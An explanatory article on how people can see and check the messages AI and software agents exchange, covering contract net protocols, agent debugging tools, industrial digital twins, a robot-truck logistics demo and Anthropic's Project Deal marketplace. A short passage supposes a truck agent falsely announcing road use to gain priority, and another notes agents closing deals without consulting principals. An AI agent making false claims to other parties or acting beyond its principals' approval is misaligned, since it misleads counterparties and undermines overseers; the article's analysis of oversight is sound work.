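# Making the messages between AI agents visible to people: logs, dashboards, digital twins and their limits

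## What it means to see the messages agents send each other

Message visibility is the extent to which people can see, understand and act on the messages that software agents send each other. A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. Agents exchange messages to divide up work or bargain over a price, and these messages are often the only evidence the people affected have of how a decision was made.

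The idea of an agent is older than current AI. Weyns and Oquendo (2019), in *An Architectural Style for Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, use the standard 1995 definition, a computer system "capable of flexible autonomous action in order to meet its design objectives". This definition doesn't require language or learning. Recent agents usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned to write by processing large amounts of text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such an agent as a model plus the software around it, which provides tools, a memory and communication protocols. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. In a negotiation, the other side is the counterparty.

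How much people can see depends heavily on whose agents they are. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company where a human-resources agent processing a new hire has to coordinate with an IT agent that sets up accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay. The company configures all three agents and can keep every message. When different organisations deploy the agents, there may be no common protocol or oversight, and each organisation ordinarily holds only the messages its own agent sent and received.

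Messages between agents came to matter in one warehouse system when the agents took over assigning transport tasks from a central server. Egemin, a company that builds transport systems, traditionally ran its driverless vehicles from a server that planned the schedule, sent commands and continually polled the vehicles for their status. Operators watched and stepped in when needed, and Weyns and Oquendo note that the single point of control made errors easy to diagnose. But customers wanted systems that adapted without an operator. Between 2004 and 2007, Egemin's engineers and a university group built a version with one agent for each vehicle and one for each transport task, and the agents decided among themselves which vehicle would carry what. With this version, an operator can't find out why a pallet is late by checking one central plan.

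### One message, and the protocol around it

The classic way for agents to share out work is the contract net protocol, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, tried out on a simulated network of sensors and processors that tracked vehicle traffic. One of the messages in that simulation is a bid:

| Field | Entry | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To | 25 | The receiver, a node with a task to give out |
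| From | 42 | The sender, a node with sensors |
| Type | BID | What kind of message this is |
| Contract | 22-3-1 | A number shared by all messages about this task |
| Content | Position 62N 9W; sensors S1, S2 and T1 | What node 42 has to offer |

Node 25, the manager for this task, broadcasts an announcement that names the task (collect sensor data and extract features from it), the conditions for bidding (have a sensor, be in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Each sensor node ranks the announcements it has received by its distance from their managers, and bids to the nearest manager just before the deadline. The manager then picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors and sends out awards. Node 42's award lists sensors S1 and S2 but leaves out T1, and no field gives a reason for the omission.

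After the award, the contractor does the work and the manager processes the results. The roles are not permanent, and a contractor can also split its task, announce the parts, and become a manager itself. A large job can therefore leave a tree of contracts in which no node took part in all of them.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later made a version of this an official standard. In its *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification* (FIPA, 2002), the manager sends a call for proposals, and agents answer with a proposal or a refusal. After the deadline, the manager accepts one, several or none of the proposals and rejects the rest. Late proposals are automatically rejected, with lateness given as the reason. Once the manager accepts a proposal, the agent that made it is committed to performing the task. It finishes by reporting completion, a result,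 or failure.

A companion standard, the *ACL Message Structure Specification* (FIPA, 2002), defines the format of the messages. It lists thirteen possible fields, of which only the message type is compulsory. An agent can omit the sender to stay anonymous. Conversation numbers must be globally unique, partly so that agents can "reason across historical records of conversations". The drafters therefore already had stored records in mind, but for agents to read. None of the fields gives the time of sending, which someone reading a log would expect, so the software that carries or stores the messages has to add it.

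Even in this protocol, agents don't all get the same information. Everyone on the network can receive a broadcast announcement, but only the manager receives the bids. A losing bidder has its own bid and, under the FIPA version, a rejection. The bidder's ranking of tasks and the manager's ranking of bids decide the outcome, but neither agent sends its ranking to anyone.

### How developers watched, and what free text changed

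Programmers who built agent systems needed to see the messages between agents, so the platforms came with tools for this. Pasman (2008), in *Architecture of Java-based Agent Frameworks*, found two basic kinds of tool under various names. Sniffers, tracers and communication monitors displayed the messages passing through the system, while introspectors and mind inspectors displayed an agent's internal state. JADE, a widely used platform that followed the FIPA standards, had one of each, and its Sniffer drew messages as arrows between agents.

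Neither kind gave a full picture. Pasman found that JADE's introspector did not show enough of an agent's internals to debug it. In 2APL, a system built on top of JADE, agents acted on their simulated world through calls that bypassed JADE's messaging, so the sniffer could show every message and still miss those actions.

In *A Graphical Interface for Visualising and Debugging MASPY Agents*, Neres, Mellado and colleagues compared JADE with two other platforms, SPADE and Jason, and found similar gaps. JADE and SPADE displayed messages but not an agent's beliefs and goals; Jason did the reverse. None of the three let a developer go back to an earlier moment in the run. Their tool, for a Python framework called MASPY, adds a timeline that a developer can drag backwards while new messages keep arriving. All of these tools were for the people programming the agents, so a principal who wanted to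 know what had happened would have had to ask a programmer.

Language-model agents mostly write to each other in sentences, which are easier for people to read than FIPA's formal notation but harder for programs to process. In the older systems, a refusal carried the label "refuse", so a program could count refusals, colour them red or check that each call had received an answer. A sentence such as "this week looks difficult for us" has no label. It could be a refusal or an opening bid for more money, and the receiving agent may interpret it differently from a human reader. Reid and colleagues list misinterpretation, lost information and conversational loops among the ways groups of such agents fail.

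Errors are harder to find when agents exchange many messages. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with five developers of agent teams, who had trouble locating errors in long agent conversations. Duminică (2026), in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, attributes the problem to failures in the meaning of the conversation that don't produce code errors, and adds that the wordy logs themselves become a bottleneck. Newer tracing tools are meant to help by linking the steps of one task across agents.

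Even the older messages could be opaque to people, because designers of agent systems have traded readability for efficiency since the beginning. Smith, for example, allowed a manager and contractor to switch to a private code mid-message because it was shorter and took less processing.

### Ways of showing the messages

The simplest way to show messages to people is a live chat channel, where the agents post and people read along. It keeps the order and wording of the exchange, and a person may be able to interrupt, but somebody has to be reading at the time. A stored message log can be read later and searched, for example for every message with one conversation number, though people tend to open a log after something has gone wrong.

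A query service lets a person ask for an agent's state, messages or reasons without reading the whole log. FIPA standardised a similar exchange between agents, in which one agent asks whether something is true, or which objects fit a description, and the other may answer or refuse. The same design can serve a person. But an agent that answers a query is writing a new message, so when it gives its reasons afterwards, somebody still has to check them against what it sent at the time.

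Dashboards summarize activity and let the reader open the detail. The MASPY interface, for example, opens on counts of agents, messages, intentions and environments, which the reader can click through. Counts help the reader notice a problem, such as refusals doubling since noon, but do little to explain it.

Mariani, Picone and Ricci (2022), in *About Digital Twins, agents, and multiagent systems*, define a digital twin as a software replica of a physical asset, synchronised in both directions, so changes in the machine show up in the replica and commands to the replica can reach the machine. They suggest leaving monitoring, event logging and remote operation to the twin, and planning and decisions to the agents. Under that division, a twin can show a plant operator that a conveyor has stopped, but it doesn't show the agreement between agents that stopped it unless the designers link that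 agreement to the twin, as some industrial systems do.

### Who sees, when, and which layer

Three questions separate one arrangement from another, and the answers differ a good deal from system to system.

The parties who might see the messages are the principal, the counterparty, the operator who runs the system from day to day, the developer who built it, and an outside auditor. Showing a record to one of them can harm another. For example, a principal may want a full account of a negotiation but have good reason to keep it from the counterparty.

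A person may follow the agents' messages live, review them before an agent commits, or read the record afterwards. In FIPA's contract net, the commitment is made when the manager accepts a proposal, so the useful time for a human check is between the proposal's arrival and the manager's reply. That gap can be very short, because the manager in Smith's contract net could award a contract as soon as a satisfactory bid came in, without waiting for the deadline.

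Messages are one layer of what people can see of agents, and actions are another, as the 2APL case showed. Many language-model agents also write out reasoning before they act, and agents that control equipment leave traces in the physical world. These layers may not match. If an agent sends a message that it has moved a pallet, that is only the agent's claim, and a person who wants to check it has to look at the warehouse or at a digital twin fed by its sensors.

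### A bargain with a complete log

Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to 60 for something and a seller's agent may accept as little as 40. Each side keeps its limit, called its reservation value, private. The seller's agent opens at 75 and the buyer's at 45. They move to 62 and 50. The seller's agent then proposes 55, and the buyer's agent accepts.

The difference between the limits, 60 − 40 = 20, is the gain for the two sides to divide. The buyer gets 60 − 55 = 5 of it. The seller gets 55 − 40 = 15, or three quarters.

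A complete log of this negotiation contains all six messages but neither side's limit. If both agents followed their instructions, a reader can infer only that the seller's limit was at most 55 and the buyer's was at least 55. The limits could have been 54 and 56, in which case the two sides split a gain of 2 evenly, or 54 and 90, in which case the buyer took 35 of a total gain of 36. The buyer knows its own gain was 5 but not that the seller's was 15, so it can't tell from even a complete log whether its agent bargained well.

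FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* notes that an agent may bid one price while being prepared to accept another. The specification excludes from its scope agents that have a motive to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information.

It might also help if the buyer's agent wrote out its reasoning before each offer. The reasoning might well include the buyer's limit of 60, and the buyer could check how hard the agent tried to stay below it. But the seller would like to read it too, because the seller's agent could then hold out for 59. An auditor who could see both limits and had a duty to keep them secret could work out the split without giving either side an advantage.

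### Access, legibility and the power to intervene

People can have access to a record without being able to understand it, and one example predates language models. In *Debugging agent interactions*, Flater (2001) simulated a small factory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using an agent toolkit called Zeus. A supervising agent, the Guardian, used contract net to offer three jobs at once to three workcells named Good, Cheap and Fast. Good and Cheap needed two time slots per job, Fast needed one, and there was room for all three jobs. Yet Fast and Cheap repeatedly got one job each, and the third job was left unassigned.

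Zeus displayed the messages between agents, and the developers enlarged the mailboxes so that they could recall every one. They counted two rejections and seven refusals but could not tell why any of the refusals had happened. They changed budgets, costs, deadlines and bargaining strategies, and turned on verbose debugging, but learned nothing from the debugging output. Under FIPA's standard, refusals should carry a reason, so Flater modified Zeus to include one. Flater also attached reasons to internal failures that produced no message.

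The cause was then fairly easy to guess. All three workcells had bid on the first job, and Good and Cheap had provisionally scheduled it and refused the other two jobs as infeasible. Cheap won. Good lost, which left its schedule free, but it had already refused the other jobs. Fast got the second job and had no room for the third. Two of the seven refusals were automatic replies from Good and Fast to the Guardian's own rejections, and they hid the fact that the Guardian had ended those talks. The developers had full access to the messages from the start, but the messages lacked a field giving the reason for each refusal. The simulation was small and had a single kind of fault, so it provides little evidence of how often a reason field would be enough. A reason written by a language model would also need more checking than a code set by a scheduler.

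A person may understand a record but too late to change the outcome. In the earlier example of the bargain at 55, a buyer who reads the seller's last proposal before the agent answers can tell the agent to hold at 52, but by the next morning the deal has been made at 55. The tools also differ in whether they let people intervene. A sniffer only displays messages, whereas JADE's platform controller could suspend or kill an agent, and the MASPY interface has a button that pauses the whole system.

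A stop message sent through the ordinary channel does not necessarily stop the agent that receives it. Under FIPA's rules, "cancel" tells the other agent that the sender no longer wants the action done. To halt work already under way, the sender has to make a separate request, which the other agent can ignore.

The step at which a protocol commits an agent therefore matters as much as the display. Flater eventually fixed the problem by making bids non-binding. After the Guardian accepted a bid, the workcell either confirmed or backed out, and if it backed out, the Guardian could turn to another bidder. In a simplified model with two workcells, the original rules lost a job in 36 of 66 possible sequences of events, and the new rules lost none in 72. Flater wanted to get the jobs scheduled, but a system could also wait for a person between acceptance and confirmation.

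## Industrial and logistics agents shown through a digital twin

With a digital twin, people can check agents' messages about machinery against data from the machinery itself. Two research systems show agents on the same screen as the equipment. One ran at a solar plant in Jülich, Germany. The other, from the University of Cambridge, steered three small robot trucks around a map two metres square.

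### A twin for every agent

Miadowicz and colleagues point out in *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) that a digital twin of the equipment alone leaves out the agents that make the decisions. Their framework, from the German Aerospace Center, gives each software agent its own twin.

These twins follow the Asset Administration Shell, an industrial standard for describing an asset so that different vendors' software can read the description. A shell is made up of submodels, and an agent's shell has two. The Capabilities submodel lists what the agent can achieve, such as running the plant. The Skills submodel lists the functions it carries out to achieve this, such as heating up or cooling down. Some details of a skill stay fixed, including its required inputs, network address and time limit, while others, chiefly its execution state and result, change as the agent works. Links connect each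 capability to its skills, so an operator who notices that the plant is slow to start can find the step causing the delay.

None of these fields records a reason. Miadowicz and colleagues suggest that a later version could add a submodel for an agent's reasoning. For now, an operator can see that an agent has begun to stabilise the temperature but has to work out why from the weather or the instruments. Flater's developers had a similar problem when their factory agents refused jobs without explanation.

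Each agent connects to the twin through a small extra program, the agent proxy, which leaves the agent's own code unchanged. The agent first registers by sending its description to a broker, a service that checks the format of incoming data and stores it. While the agent works, the proxy keeps sending the agent's current state and results. One database holds the live values and another holds the history.

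Agents can also use the twin to instruct each other. An agent may look up another agent's address in the twin and call it directly, in which case the twin holds only what the agents report about the call. Or it may change a value in the twin, and a subscription to that value then triggers the other agent. Direct calls cause less traffic and make the agents less dependent on the broker. Going through the twin keeps the record up to date, because the record changes before the receiving agent acts. That should also help somebody investigating a failure, since the twin holds the instruction even if the receiving agent crashed before reporting anything.

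The operator sees an instruction as a changed value, such as a new target temperature, rather than as a message. The state of the agent that acts on it then changes. This is easy to chart, and it suits agents that pass each other settings. Agents that negotiate over several rounds would leave only a series of numbers, without the wording of their messages, unless the designers stored the messages as well.

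### The solar plant at Jülich

About 2,000 mirrors at the plant concentrate sunlight on a receiver in a tower, providing heat for electricity production or industry. A heat store covers periods with little or no sun. A planning agent (officially the "operation management agent") uses weather forecasts and a simplified model of the plant to work out when to start and stop, when to store heat, and what temperature and flow to aim for. To meet those targets as clouds pass, a control agent uses two cameras and a sunlight sensor to adjust the mirrors and other equipment.

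Before the digital twin was introduced, the planning agent recommended a plan, and an operator decided what to do with it and entered the settings into the control agent. The operator could see from the control room whether temperatures were in range, but only scattered software logs showed what the agents were doing.

With the twin, a timer calls the planning agent regularly, and the finished plan goes into the twin. Subscriptions start and stop the control agent at the planned times and pass on new targets whenever the plan changes. In the 2025 preprint of *From Automation to Autonomy*, the planning agent called the control agent directly to start and stop it. In the published version, those commands also go through the twin.

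The operator now sees much more than before but makes fewer decisions. Previously, a person had to enter a plan before it took effect, but now it takes effect automatically unless someone steps in. Operators can set up an alert for each new plan, but the control agent doesn't wait for their answer. Keeping the old check probably wouldn't be hard. For example, the subscription could respond to an operator's approval of the plan. But an approval step would interrupt the end-to-end automation that Miadowicz and colleagues were aiming for.

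Operators mainly use the agent directory and the dashboards. In the directory, they can look up an agent, read its description, fill in the inputs for one of its capabilities and start it, or stop a running operation. The dashboards chart the day's plan, the current targets, the number of mirrors in use and the skill the control agent is carrying out, with orange for heating up and red for stabilising. An alerting service can send an e-mail or a chat message when a skill fails, a time limit passes or the agents' states contradict each other.

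If clouds keep the control agent from reaching the planned temperature, it continues stabilising even though the planning agent has scheduled full output. The operator receives an alert, opens the dashboard and compares the target with the measured temperature. Miadowicz and colleagues describe several possible responses. The operator can lower the target through the control agent, or correct an underlying fault and restart the failed capability. If the agents can't handle the conditions, the operator can abort their run and control the plant by hand.

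The preprint described the alerts but not these options. The published paper reports no conflict that an operator had to settle during the test, so it is unknown how well the escalation works under pressure. Safety-critical control stays in dedicated controllers that react much faster, so stopping an agent through the twin is not an emergency stop for the plant.

### What thirty hours of operation tested

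Miadowicz and colleagues ran the plant's heat production with the twin for a test period of 30 hours. They checked twelve functions and six technical qualities, and the main results were these:

| Aim | What they checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Whether the twin has fields for an agent's description and current state, and whether agents and people can read them | All available |
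| Collaboration between agents | Whether agents can find, call and monitor each other and receive notifications | All available |
| Collaboration with people | Whether operators can find agents, start or stop them, watch them and receive alerts | All available |
| Speed | Average time to read or write a value | About 40 milliseconds, against a limit of 100 |
| Robustness | Errors during the test | None |

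The test for transparency was whether a feature existed. The preprint's tables give "feature availability" as the method for all twelve functions. This shows that an operator can see the control agent's state on a screen, but not that the operator will understand it or notice a fault sooner.

The twin handled 95% of requests in less than 50 milliseconds, which is a good result. But this measures how fast the twin passes data on, not how old the data are, so a day-old weather forecast would pass through as quickly as a new one.

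The absence of errors is only limited evidence of reliability. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if no errors occur in 30 hours, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 30 hours, or one every ten hours. Miadowicz and colleagues accept that a longer test might uncover faults.

Neither this study nor the Cambridge one tested trust with real users. Operators at Jülich used the dashboards during the test and occasionally started a capability themselves, but nobody measured whether they trusted the agents more, or trusted them at the right moments. To find out, researchers could plant faults in some runs, give half the operators the agents' twins and the other half only the old displays, and count the faults caught and the needless interventions. Miadowicz and colleagues leave usability to future work. In their preprint, they inferred "significant benefits" for cooperation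 between agents and people, but in the published abstract they more cautiously call the framework a "solid technical foundation", which fits the evidence better.

### When hundreds of twins negotiate

The Jülich test had only two agents, and they passed each other settings without bargaining. Factories may eventually have hundreds of machines whose twins negotiate over which one does which job, and the proactive form of the Asset Administration Shell is meant for this. A passive shell is a file of data. An active shell runs on a server and can communicate with its machine and with other shells. A proactive shell can also negotiate, using a message format and a bidding procedure from VDI/VDE 2193, a German engineering guideline. The bidding works much like the contract net.

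Dietrich, Lechler and Verl (2026), in *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications*, tested what happens as the number of shells grows. Earlier studies had used only a handful. Their simulated factory had two requester shells for every provider shell, and they repeatedly doubled its size, from one provider to 256. Each requester wanted one of five services, and each provider offered one to three of them. A requester called for proposals, waited 5 seconds for offers and took the cheapest. Each job lasted about 20 seconds.

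The negotiation scaled badly. The smallest factory finished in 22 seconds on average, but some of the larger runs took up to 360 seconds, although two jobs per provider with a 5-second wait before each should take about 50 (Dietrich and colleagues put it at about 30). Some of the delay came from starting hundreds of programs at once on one machine, which took up to 90 seconds. Requesters also needed more calls to find a free provider, from about one each with up to eight providers to about four each with 128.

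One likely cause is that offers are binding. A provider that has made an offer can't make another until the waiting time is over, even if the requester is about to choose a cheaper provider. Flater's three workcells had the same trouble with binding bids. Binding offers can confuse an operator, because the machine's twin shows it standing idle while it turns down work in its messages. The physical state is accurate but misleading, and the operator needs the messages to understand why the machine is idle.

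However, an operator can't realistically read all the messages. Each call went only to providers of the requested service, about two in five. With 256 providers, that makes roughly 100 recipients per call, so 512 requesters calling once each produce more than 50,000 deliveries before any replies. A list of jobs that no provider has taken and idle machines with a pending offer would be more useful, because the operator could use it to open the few messages that matter.

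### Robot trucks and a chat room

All the agents at Jülich belong to one plant, but logistics agents may have to cooperate across competing companies. According to figures cited in *AgentChat* (Xu, Mak and colleagues, 2023), heavy goods vehicles use only around 60% of their weight capacity and drive about 30% of their distance empty. Carriers could save money and fuel by sharing loads. But they often don't know that a nearby competitor is sending goods to the same place, and they may not want to give their business data to a central platform.

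Xu and colleagues therefore designed a platform on which each carrier runs its own agents on its own machines. Carriers send delivery requests to an agent called the orchestrator, which looks for deliveries to combine and plans the routes. Each carrier also has agents for its depots and trucks, and customers have agents that deal with the trucks when they arrive. For the demonstration, the team left out the carrier agents and gave their tasks to the depot agents. The demonstration had sixteen agents: the orchestrator, three depots, three trucks and nine customers.

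The trucks were educational robot cars that drove on two black yoga mats stitched together. A grid divided the mats into 25 locations, each with a printed marker that a truck's camera could read to find the truck's position. A web dashboard showed a digital copy of this map, with the trucks as moving dots. Next to it, the agent chat room displayed the agents' messages live and let the viewer query them. Xu and colleagues added the chat room because the map alone didn't show how the agents coordinated. Ordinary program code, not a language model, produced and interpreted the agents' short messages. The team mentioned larger AI models only as a plan for later.

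In one delivery, truck T1 reads the marker at customer C5, stops, and notifies C5's agent that it has arrived. C5's agent confirms. T1 then flashes its display to simulate unloading, and the dashboard displays a message that T1 has delivered the products. A viewer can check this by looking for C5's confirmation in the chat room and T1's dot at C5's location on the map.

The map shows only where a truck is. A real truck could stand at the right address with its doors shut, and the dashboard would look the same as if it had made the delivery. Checking that would require evidence from the customer, such as a scan of the goods.

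### What competing carriers can see

The platform is supposed to be both private and transparent, and the two aims conflict. Carriers can protect their data by choosing what they share with the orchestrator. But the chat room displays the whole exchange between agents, including which truck visits which customer and when. A competitor with access to the dashboard could use this to compile a customer list.

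Xu and colleagues do not describe a separate view for each carrier, and they made the dashboard available remotely at a fixed web address. Sharing it this way did no harm in a demonstration where one team owned all the trucks. Real carriers would presumably insist that each carrier see only its own messages and those about shared roads. They would also have to agree on who keeps the full record.

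The demonstration didn't test whether carriers would share their data. The team had fixed the routes in advance, both with and without collaboration, so no agent had to decide whether to reveal a delivery to a competitor. The design makes sharing easier by leaving each carrier in control of its agents, but whether that is enough to persuade a carrier is still unknown.

The Digital Twin Consortium's *Automated Negotiation with Digital Twins and MAGs* (multi-agent generative systems) describes a testbed by the technology companies NEC and XMPro in which agents negotiate between organisations. The data people can see depend on their role. The testbed also uses digital twins to define each side's utility function, which scores how good a possible deal would be for that side.

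This can make a twin more sensitive than a message log. In the earlier example of a bargain at 55, the messages did not include the seller's limit of 40, but a twin that contains the seller's costs and spare capacity could let the buyer estimate it. The consortium plans to measure how often negotiations close and how good the deals are, but its description includes no results yet.

### A dispute over a single-track road

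On the Cambridge map, the road between coordinates (2, 1) and (2, 3) has room for only one truck. Before entering, a truck messages nearby trucks that it is using the road, and they wait until it is free. The agents settle this among themselves, and Xu and colleagues describe no step that refers the decision to a person.

Suppose T1 announces that it is using the road, drives in and breaks down halfway. T2 waits, as the rule requires. In the chat room, a viewer sees T1's announcement and nothing after it, which could mean that T1 is just slow. The map shows that T1 has not moved for several minutes, so the viewer can tell that something is wrong.

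The viewer then has to decide what to do, with little help from the testbed. Its control panel is for configuring and starting the system, and the trucks follow fixed lines, so T2 can't take another route. A real platform would need something like the alerts and stop functions at Jülich. It would also need a rule about who may use them, because T1 and T2 could belong to different companies, whose dispatchers can't give orders to each other's trucks.

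The map could also expose a false claim. A truck might announce that it is using the road while it is still some distance away, so that the others have to let it through first. Someone reading only the chat room couldn't tell, but the map would show the truck's position. One team had programmed all the trucks in the demonstration, so there was no reason for false claims, but competing carriers would have a motive to make them.

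However, this check is not fully independent, because a truck's position on the map comes from the truck's own camera. If the camera misreads a marker, the truck's messages and its dot on the map will show the same error. An overhead camera or a sensor in the road would provide better evidence. Operators at Jülich have a better check, because they can compare the agents' reports with the plant's own measuring systems in the control room.

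Old data are another problem. When a truck's dot stops moving, the truck may have stopped or lost its connection. An alert after a period of silence would catch a lost connection, but not an agent that keeps reporting promptly while working from an outdated forecast. It would help to show both when the sensor took each reading and when the reading arrived. *Digital Twins for Supply Chains*, from Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, treats the removal of outdated information from multi-agent systems as a research topic of its own.

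A twin also can't show why an agent gave way. In the demonstration, the trucks waited because they were programmed to. If T2's company had agreed to let T1 go first in return for a payment, the map would look the same. The twin might narrow the possible reasons, for example by showing that T2 was empty and in no hurry, but the viewer would still have to guess.

Xu and colleagues describe their system as a demonstration, with three trucks and a single fixed example of collaboration, and say it can't be used to study larger systems. They report no test with carriers, dispatchers or other users, so the paper provides no evidence on whether seeing the chat room makes anybody trust the agents more.

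### Trying out an intervention in the twin first

Before overruling the agents, an operator may want to know what will happen next. The Cambridge testbed has no predictive features, and the Jülich framework shows what the agents are doing now but doesn't forecast how they would react to a change. *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies twins that make such forecasts, using simulated networks of 8 to 64 agents.

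If a digital twin is wrong about one agent, the error can spread to that agent's neighbours. Nguyen and Nguyen approximate the error after step k as e_k = J_k e_{k−1} + d, where J_k measures how strongly the predicted next state responds to small changes in the current one, and d is the new error that the step adds. If J is a constant number and d is zero, a starting error of 1 shrinks to about 0.06 after four steps when J is 0.5 but grows to about 2.1 when J is 1.2. An operator may therefore be able to rely on one twin much further ahead than another, even if both are equally accurate now.

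Nguyen and Nguyen used this information to flag forecasts that were likely to fail. It helped in networks of oscillators, units that each have their own rhythm and influence their neighbours' rhythms. On larger networks, a standard score for detecting failures (from 0 to 1) improved by 0.13 for familiar types of layout and by 0.09 for new ones. It didn't help in networks where the agents gradually converge on a common value, because errors die out by themselves.

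The twin was also used to choose between possible interventions, such as cutting a connection between two agents. One method chose the change with the best predicted outcome, and another chose the change whose course the twin could track most accurately. With a simplified twin of the oscillators, choosing by predicted outcome fell short of the best available result by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.090 for a random choice and 0.173 for choosing by accuracy. Since choosing by accuracy did worse than chance, an operator shouldn't prefer an intervention merely because the twin can predict it well.

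These simulated agents followed fixed equations. An agent that bargains for a company might change its strategy once an operator steps in, and a twin trained only on the agent's earlier behaviour could miss the change.

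## An office marketplace where agents bargained in Slack

An operator can check an agent's claim about a truck against the truck's position on a map. Checking whether an agent bargained well is harder, because no sensor measures what the other side would have paid. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on this problem. Anthropic had its Claude models trade the same goods for the same people in four separate markets, and let its employees read the bargaining in two of them.

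The trading lasted a week in December 2025, and 69 employees of the San Francisco office took part. In the one market where the trades were real, their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

### How the market worked

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, asking what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became that agent's standing instructions. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Another wanted to come across as nice, since the other traders were coworkers. Everyone had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person's agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

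The agents traded in channels on Slack, a workplace chat system. A program went through them in random order, and on its turn each agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary sentences, with no fixed protocol like the contract net. Once trading began, nobody could step in, and the agents didn't consult their principals during a negotiation or ask for approval before closing a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

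Four versions of the market ran at the same time:

| Run | Model behind the agents | Visible in the company's Slack | Real goods changed hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Opus for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | No | No |
| D | Opus for everyone | No | No |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the company's leading model at the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. Participants didn't know which model represented them, and they learned that run A was the real one only after completing a survey. Someone following run B in Slack could therefore read every offer without knowing that about half the agents ran on a weaker model.

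### What the weaker model cost

In the two mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Opus agents also got better prices. For the 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, the Opus agent got $3.64 more per item on average.

Anthropic then used all 782 deals from the four markets to separate the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05.

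It matters that these estimates compare sales of the same item. dgallitelli, a blogger who went through the study's technical appendix, gives the plain average price for each pairing:

| | Opus buyer | Haiku buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus seller | $18.63 | $24.18 |
| Haiku seller | $18.84 | $19.69 |

The pairings traded different things, so the plain averages reflect both how well the agents bargained and what the goods were worth. Haiku was slightly better than Opus at selling to an Opus buyer if we go by the left-hand column alone, but that difference could come from the goods.

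The same-item estimates also have a weakness, because the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic points out that the figures may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. But to a seller, an agent that finds a keener buyer is worth as much as one that haggles well.

Earlier simulations had similar results. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine older models haggled over real consumer products, and the more capable models generally got better deals. The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When the weak GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal the two effects were about equal. One possible reason for the difference is that the simulated sellers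 knew the wholesale cost of the goods and the buyers didn't.

### What the participants noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their Opus deals on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concluded that the people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

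The fairness averages are consistent with that, but both ends of the scale mean "unfair", so deals that were unfair in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, one deal rated 2 and another rated 6 also average 4.

Participants also ranked the four runs by what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because with so few participants the true share preferring Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%. A standard test would have counted the result as more than chance only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. A study would need about 170 such people to have a good chance of detecting a real preference of 61%.

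Participants ranked whole bundles of goods. Someone who preferred the Haiku run because the agent had found a much-wanted book may still have noticed that they overpaid for it by $3.

The survey showed participants their results from all four runs, without the names of the models, so they could make a comparison that nobody could make in an ordinary market. They may have thought two or three dollars too little to care about, or they may have rated each deal by itself without comparing prices. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't test how people judge a deal when they have the log of only one market.

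### Why a readable negotiation can hide a poor price

A person reading a single log can miss a bad result, as the sale of one bicycle shows. Celine's agent, running on Opus, asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair. Rowan's agent, playing a cowboy, mentioned the tyres and a latch and offered $55. They settled on $65. In another run with the same seller and buyer, Celine's agent ran on Haiku and sold the bike for $38.

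With only the log of the $38 sale, Celine could check whether the agent had described the bike honestly, replied to each offer and stayed above the lowest acceptable price. Even if the agent had done all of this, the bike would still have sold for $27 less than in the other sale. The log contains only the offers that the agents made, not those that a better agent would have obtained.

In the earlier example of a bargain at 55, the missing facts were the private limits. Here, Rowan's agent had announced the buyer's limit by posting that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, but knowing this didn't settle the matter. Celine could work out from the post that there was a lot to gain, but not how much of that gain a competent agent usually gets.

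Rowan, on the other hand, could have learned something from the log. Rowan's agent revealed its budget before it had heard a price, whereas Zhu and colleagues told their simulated buyers not to reveal theirs unless necessary. A log can show a mistake like this, as well as a broken limit. Zhu and colleagues found buyers' agents that overspent and sellers' agents that sold below cost, and a principal who knows the limit can catch either from the final price alone. A deal that breaks no rule but is worse than it could have been is much harder to spot.

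Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35, which looks like a reasonable concession. Opus asked $60 for the same stone, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku's lower opening price accounted for $20 of the $30 difference. Someone reading the Haiku log for signs of weak bargaining would probably notice the $5 concession and miss the larger loss from the opening price.

Both examples are far from typical. The $27 gap on the bike is more than seven times the average gap for items that both models sold. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since each run was a single negotiation.

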